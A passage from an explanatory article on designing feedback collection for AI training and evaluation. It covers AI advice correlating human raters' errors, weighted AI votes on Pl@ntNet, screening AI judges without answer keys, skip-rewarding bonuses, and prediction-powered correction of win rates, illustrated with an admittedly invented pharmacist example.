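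Practice may also account for about half of the headline gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters behind the 91.3% included people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while those behind the 89.3% were mostly new to the task. In the later round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and evidence raised it only to 90.5%.

### When everyone gets the same bad advice

AI help can make each rater more accurate and still make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose, as in the jury theorem example, that 25 independent raters are each right 70% of the time. They then all see the same AI verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and each rater copies it on half of the questions.

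| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One rater is right** | 70% | 75% |
| **Majority of 25 is right** | 98% | 81% |

The majority of raters is nearly always right when the AI is right, but only 6% of the time when the AI is wrong, since each rater then has only a 35% chance of being right. The raters' errors have become correlated because they now share a source, the AI.

Something like this happened in *Right, No Matter Why*, a 2023 health study by Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues. Three hundred Americans rated how true ten health statements were, saw an AI's opinion, and rated them again. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong for five statements. Before seeing the advice, each group's average rating was right for three of those five.

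A bare "true" or "false" changed none of these three verdicts. Adding a poor explanation, such as one about cats when the statement was about people, changed one. When the wrong answer came with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT, all three verdicts became wrong.

Five statements are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and participants had little incentive to be accurate. But the result is a reason to be cautious about explanations, which developers often add to help people judge advice. People's stated trust in the system also poorly predicted how much they changed their ratings, especially when the explanation was plausible, so developers can't identify raters who rely too much on an AI just by asking how much they trust it.

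An AI can also notice an error that a whole panel misses. For *EduPanel*, 12 experts rated teaching videos, and all of them accepted a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, but the AI rater caught the error. After the experts saw the AI's comments on all the videos, they agreed with each other more, with alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50, and their scores moved closer to the reference scores. However, the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, and the improvement was smaller when measured against a reference based only on the experts' first ratings. The experts may also have agreed more simply because they had all read the same comments.

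As a precaution, developers can record each rater's label before showing the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. It didn't stop people in the health study from following bad advice, but it at least gives the developer a set of labels that the advice hasn't affected.

### Giving the AI a vote

Lefort and colleagues also tested letting an AI vote alongside Pl@ntNet's users. At first they treated the AI as one more user, whose votes counted for more as it identified more species.

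The AI's votes soon outweighed everyone else's. It can vote on millions of photographs, so it identifies more species than any person could, which increases its weight. If it named all 11,425 species in the dataset correctly, and earned only the tenth of a point that users get for other people's photographs, its weight would be about 30. Three people who had each identified 100 species would have a combined weight of less than 25. Pl@ntNet trains its next model on the winning labels, so each model would mostly learn from the previous model's answers, including its mistakes.

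The researchers then tried three ways to limit the AI:

- It always votes, with a fixed weight of 1.7.
- It can use that weight to mark a label as doubtful, but not to change the label.
- It votes with a weight of 1.7 only when its confidence reaches a set level.

The weight of the AI's vote was set at 1.7 so that the AI can't validate a label alone, which takes a total weight of 2. But its vote can still stop two mistaken users who each have almost that much weight. If each has a weight of 1.95, the AI's opposing vote reduces their share of the total to 3.9/5.6, or 69.6%, just below the 70% that a valid label needs.

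The third option, with a confidence level of 0.7, worked best. It matched experts' labels most often and kept the most photographs for training. However, the AI's confidence scores were too low overall on the expert-labelled photographs, and too high for its most confident predictions on photographs that users disagreed about. Lefort and colleagues therefore advise against using this method before correcting the confidence scores.

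The limit of 1.7 also has a weakness, because Pl@ntNet suggests species to users before they choose a name. If a newcomer with a weight of 0.74 accepts the AI's suggestion and the AI then votes for the same species, the total is 2.44 and the label is valid, even though both votes might reflect only the AI's prediction. To prevent this, Pl@ntNet could leave out the AI's vote whenever the user has simply accepted its suggestion.

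### Checking an AI rater without an answer key

All of these studies used correct answers for scoring, which came from an exam key, trained fact-checkers or botanists. A developer labelling new answers may have no correct answers to check them against. Jain and colleagues expect correct answers to become harder to collect as AI raters improve, because the experts who supply them may no longer be more accurate than the AI.

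In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe checks for AI raters that don't need an answer key. They tested the checks on a coach for dental hygiene students. Versions of two small language models wrote 1,200 pieces of feedback, and five AI raters scored them using a rubric with seven criteria, such as correctness and safety.

| Question | Result |
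|---|---|
| **Are the scores usable?** | GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets, so those scores couldn't separate good responses from bad ones. |
| **Does the rater notice a broken response?** | Thirty-five responses ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. Four raters marked them down sharply for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B hardly did. |
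| **Does it rank responses as other raters do?** | On six of the seven criteria, two of the three smaller raters agreed with the two large commercial ones about as well as those two agreed with each other. |
| **Does it favour models from its own family?** | The researchers found no clear sign of this. |
| **Would a different rater change the decision?** | The raters as a group did not clearly favour either model. |

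The check with broken responses is the most convincing, because anyone can see that a page of repeated text is bad feedback. A rater that misses it probably can't be trusted with subtler faults, but one that catches it might still lack the knowledge to judge an answer about gum disease.

Agreement with other AI raters is weaker evidence. The two commercial raters did not agree very closely with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.58 on correctness and 0.34 on safety, so matching that level of agreement is a modest achievement. DeShong and colleagues point out that AI raters may also share a bias. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the reference answers for correctness, and no dental expert checked them.

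Developers can at least use disagreement between raters to decide which responses an expert should check. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39 responses in which no other rater reported any. These reports may be false alarms, or the other raters may have missed real inventions. A developer who went by the majority would dismiss all 39, which would be a mistake if they were like GPT-5's flags in Cecil and Freedman's study. Those flags looked almost entirely wrong until medical experts reviewed them and upheld most.

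A developer can also look for contradictions in an AI rater's judgements. For example, the rater might approve "you can take these two drugs together" in one conversation and "you must not take these two drugs together" in another. If this happens with 12 of 100 such pairs, at least 12 of the 200 judgements are wrong. The real number could be much higher, because a rater that chose the wrong answer in every pair would never contradict itself.

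Only experts can find that kind of error. DeShong and colleagues propose a last stage in which dental hygiene experts grade responses without seeing the AI raters' scores. An AI rater would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers have not done this yet, so they don't know whether any of the five AI raters can recognise good dental advice.

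## How would one set up feedback for a subject most raters do not know?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions about medicines, each with one answer from model A and one from model B. The developer wants to know which model is better and to train the next model on the preferences. Sixty general raters can label every pair three times. Four pharmacists have a total of 125 hours, enough for 1,500 judgements if a pair of short answers takes five minutes to check. These figures and the results below are invented.

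### Splitting the question

"Which answer is better?" asks about pharmacology and prose at once. The developer can ask smaller questions and give each to people who can answer it:

| Question | Who answers | Options |
|---|---|---|
| **Do the two answers contradict each other on a medical point?** | General raters | Yes, no |
| **Which answer fits the official leaflet beside it better?** | General raters | A, B, no difference, can't tell |
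| **Which answer is easier to understand?** | General raters | A, B, no difference |
| **Is the advice in each answer correct and safe?** | Pharmacists | Yes, no, depends on missing information |
| **Does either answer omit a warning the patient needs?** | Pharmacists | A, B, both, neither |

The leaflet gives general raters evidence without anybody's verdict on it, because verdicts led to over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

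The developer then needs a rule for turning these answers into a preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes one for legal questions. If the source documents contain the answer, the rule compares two responses on four criteria in order: whether they attempt an answer, faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which they differ decides the winner. If the documents don't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that tries. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

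For medicines, the order might be safety, correctness, completeness and then ease of reading. The warm answer that approves simvastatin with clarithromycin loses on safety. The developer can also record which criterion decided each pair to find out how many preferences depend only on style. Under a strict order, however, a trivial inaccuracy outweighs any amount of clarity, so the pharmacists have to define "incorrect" carefully.

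### What to offer a rater who isn't sure

Snapshot Serengeti had no "I don't know" button, because Swanson and colleagues found that undergraduates overused one in a small prototype. Raters of drug answers still need a way to abstain, and other sites let users record doubt.

iSpot asks anyone who suggests a name to choose one of three levels of confidence, from "I'm as sure as I can be" down to "It might be this". Silvertown and colleagues wanted to encourage people to use whatever knowledge they had. In their account of how the site picks a name, only reputations count, so the confidence level mainly informs other users.

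On iNaturalist, people who are unsure of the species can give a less exact name, such as "ladybird". Similarly, raters who can't tell which of two answers about a drug is right can record only that the answers contradict each other, which is enough reason to send the pair to a pharmacist.

Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) saw the correct answer and had to put correctness ahead of length, fluency and politeness. They could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". A developer should split that last option in two, because a rater who picks "both bad" has judged that neither answer should serve as a model of good advice, while a rater who picks "cannot judge" is only saying that somebody else should look.

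Raters also need an option to mark a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who see no difference will choose at random when forced to pick, and shows that the reward model then learns the wrong strength of preference. Suppose 45% of raters prefer A, 5% prefer B and half see no difference. A gets 90% of the votes from raters with a preference, but would get only about 70% of all votes if everyone had to pick.

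These options can change the results substantially. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the distribution of answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know".

### Paying people to skip

Raters who earn a fixed amount per item have a reason to guess or to click "can't tell". Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus that discourages both. The developer mixes in items with known answers and sets a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which an answer is worth having. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. On the items with known answers, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

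A rater who is right with probability p therefore expects answering to multiply the bonus by p/T. This is more than 1 only when p is above T, so it pays to answer above the threshold and skip below it. With T at 75%, three known-answer items and a maximum of $1, the bonus starts at 0.75³, or 42 cents:

| Known-answer items | Bonus |
|---|---|
| **Three right** | $1.00 |
| **Two right, one skipped** | $0.75 |
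| **One right, two skipped** | $0.56 |
| **Three skipped** | $0.42 |
| **Any wrong** | $0 |

Someone who guesses on all three two-option items earns 12.5 cents on average, while someone who skips them all earns 42 cents. The 42 cents buys no answers, but Shah and Zhou prove that if skipping everything earned only the minimum, no payment rule would give a person who knows none of the answers a reason to do it.

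Shah and Zhou tested the bonus on nine tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, ranging from labelling images to recognising speech, with 35 workers for each version of a task. Workers offered the bonus made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers paid a fixed amount per correct answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes usually improved too, often with half as many errors or fewer, and the total cost was similar or lower. Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary because workers had little time to understand the rule.

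The bonus makes raters act on their own confidence, which may be mistaken. A rater who is certain that clarithromycin is harmless will answer every time and lose money only if a known-answer item tests that belief.

### Is stated confidence worth collecting?

Workers in Shah and Zhou's experiments were more often right when they reported more confidence. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, found almost no such relationship on a harder task. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, to judge which of four tiers of management journal had published a research idea. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.056 for the senior group and 0.095 for the junior one. The senior group's familiarity with a topic didn't predict accuracy either. Even their majority vote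 was right only 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so there was little accuracy for confidence to predict.

Raters may also stay confident when an argument is bad. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments with and without logical fallacies, and were only slightly less confident about the comments that contained a fallacy.

Asking raters how much better one answer is than the other gives mixed results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had called the preferred response "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found that adding raters' stated strength of preference improved a reward model by 0.6 points, which could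 be chance. Using the level of agreement between raters improved it by 3.0 points.

In the medicines project, the developer can ask raters whether they are sure or unsure of each label, then compare how often "sure" and "unsure" labels are right on items with known answers. If "sure" labels are right 85% of the time and "unsure" ones 60%, the question is useful. If both are right about 60% of the time, the question only slows raters down.

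### Finding and testing the raters

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited specialists for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. They required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. They also looked for a record of promotion and management. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

Grading this carefully is slow. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders wrote detailed reasons for their choices. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, which comes to about 2,000 hours per model, or fewer if graders ranked several pieces of work at once.

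Data firms recruit on a larger scale. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). In the article, an unemployed writer describes being interviewed by an AI that asked specific questions about her CV. She then had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and other workers reviewed them. The project stopped two days after she joined.

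Interviews and background checks can help establish that somebody is a pharmacist, but not that they know about a particular drug interaction or will look it up. A quiz is a better test of this if its questions resemble the work. When projects last only a few days, raters don't build up the record needed to weight their ratings by reputation.

For the medicines project, two pharmacists independently answer 100 known-answer items, 20 on each of five topics such as doses, side effects and interactions. They replace any item they disagree on. Some items should contain a wrong answer that sounds reassuring, and applicants should have the same leaflets and search tools they will have at work.

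When many people apply, a low pass mark lets some through by guessing. If 300 applicants guess on 20 two-option items, about six will get at least 15 right, but usually nobody will reach 17. Raters who pass on side effects but fail on interactions should label only side effects. If hardly anybody passes on interactions, the developer learns early that those pairs need a pharmacist.

### Collecting the labels and dividing the pharmacists' time

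Raters work without seeing each other's labels or the models' names, and the form varies which model's answer comes first. The answers can still reveal the model. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Before looking at any labels, the developer draws 400 of the 10,000 pairs at random as the audit sample. The sample has to include pairs that raters skipped, or the audit would cover only questions that somebody felt able to answer. The pharmacists judge these pairs without knowing what the general raters chose. They also review pairs that mention a dangerous combination, contain contradictory answers or divide the raters.

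| Use of the pharmacists' time | Pairs | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Known-answer items, two pharmacists each** | 100 | 200 |
| **Audit sample, with a second opinion on 100 pairs** | 400 | 500 |
| **Dangerous, contradictory or disputed pairs** | 400 | 400 |
| **Held back until the audit is finished** | 400 | 400 |

The second opinions show how often pharmacists disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the pairs, one pharmacist's label is a weak standard for judging anyone else's.

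### Correcting the score

To calculate a score, the developer needs a provisional winner for every pair, even if it is only the answer that raters found clearer. Suppose model A wins 62% of 10,000 pairs according to the general raters' labels. The 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 63%, but it doesn't account for mistakes that raters share.

In the audit, the pharmacists reverse 72 of A's wins and 32 of B's. The general raters have therefore given A 40 wins too many in 400 pairs, or 10 percentage points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. For a win rate, it subtracts the error found in the audit:

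corrected score = 62% − (72 − 32) / 400 = 52%

This works without any assumption about why the cheap labels are wrong. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

√(v₁/n + v₂/N)

Here n is the 400 audited pairs and N is the other 9,600. v₁ is the variance across the audited pairs when each wrong A win counts as +1, each wrong B win as −1 and every other pair as 0, which gives 104/400 − 0.1² = 0.25. The variance of the general raters' labels, v₂, is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24, and it adds very little to the standard error because N is so large. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

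The pharmacists' 400 labels would have given a standard error of 2.5 points by themselves (√(0.52 × 0.48 / 400)). The developer has paid for 30,000 labels that add nothing to the precision of the score. If the pharmacists had reversed only 20 of A's wins and 4 of B's, the result would be very different:

| | 72 and 32 reversals | 20 and 4 reversals |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected score for A** | 52% | 58% |
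| **Standard error, corrected score** | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| **Standard error, pharmacists' labels alone** | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| **95% confidence interval, corrected score** | 47–57% | 55–61% |

In the second case, A is clearly better. Without the general raters, the pharmacists would have had to judge about 1,400 pairs to reach the same precision. When two models are about equally good, the correction helps only if specialists reverse fewer than roughly a quarter of the general raters' labels.

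A tuned version of the method can benefit from worse labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a formula that multiplies the cheap labels' contribution by a number λ, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives the calculation above. In the first case the best λ is about 0.48, which reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, as if the pharmacists had judged about 520 pairs instead of 400.

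Chen and colleagues also prove that the older approach, which estimates the raters' error rates and corrects for them, is less precise than prediction-powered inference. With 72 and 32 reversals, the older approach would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using cheap labels for only some of the items can also be better than using them for all. The developer might use the general raters' labels for side effects and rely on the pharmacists alone for interactions.

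*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) describes a use of the method at Amazon, with an AI rater's labels supplementing human ones. On a benchmark for ranked results, adding the AI's labels to 30 human labels cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would have achieved. In a live system, 100 human labels and two hours of experts' time were enough to pick the best of three versions, and a later test on customers confirmed the choice.

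These calculations need a random audit sample, so the developer has to leave out the disputed pairs that the pharmacists reviewed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where the choice of which models raters compare next depends on earlier results, but the developer then has to use the extended version of the formula.

An overall correction also gives little information about any single topic. If only 40 of the audited pairs concern interactions, an estimate for that topic from the pharmacists' labels has a standard error of about 8 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes.

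### Repairing the labels used for training

The audit found that 104 of the 400 provisional winners it checked were wrong (26%), which suggests that about 2,600 of the full 10,000 are wrong. It identifies only the 104 in the sample. Suppose the developer reversed 1,000 of A's wins at random to bring A's share down from 62% to the correct 52%. About 29% of A's wins are wrong, so this would correct about 290 labels and make about 710 correct ones wrong. A's share would then be right, but the number of wrong labels would have risen from about 2,600 to about 3,020.

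The developer can learn more by sorting the audited pairs by topic and by whether the raters agreed:

| Type of label | Pairs audited | Winners the pharmacists upheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Side effects and general questions, raters agreed** | 180 | 91% |
| **Side effects and general questions, raters split** | 80 | 75% |
| **Doses and interactions, raters split** | 60 | 60% |
| **Doses and interactions, raters agreed** | 80 | 45% |

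In this example, the raters do worst where they agree about doses and interactions, because they share the same false beliefs. A developer who kept only unanimous labels would keep these errors.

Down-weighting suits labels that are right more often than not. The developer can train the reward model to expect the recorded winner to be better with a probability of 91% or 75%, instead of treating every label as certain. But if a type of label is wrong more often than right, even a small positive weight pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The 45% figure has a confidence interval of about 35% to 56%, so the developer can't be sure that these labels are worse than a coin toss, but has no good reason to train on them either.

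Dropping labels does little harm. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting responses with no real preference behind them. Here, that would include winners that raters picked after saying they couldn't tell. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), models did better when trained on only the pairs that a small model had labelled most confidently. That method would also keep the small model's confident mistakes about drugs.

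If the developer drops both groups of labels about doses and interactions, 6,500 labels remain and the error rate falls from 26% to about 14%. But the reward model then gets no examples from the topics where a wrong answer is most dangerous, so the pharmacists should use the 400 judgements they held back to cover those topics.

They could also use an AI rater to relabel more pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI raters the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight labelled examples for each new pair, and some later raters could also search the web. The pharmacists could supply examples about drug interactions, then test the AI rater on audited pairs it hasn't seen. Its labels are worth using on a topic only if it agrees with the pharmacists on that topic much more often than the general raters did.

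The developer should keep the audited pairs out of the training data, because they are also the best test of the finished reward model. The old audit doesn't apply to the new model's answers, so the pharmacists need to judge a new random sample before anyone corrects that model's score.
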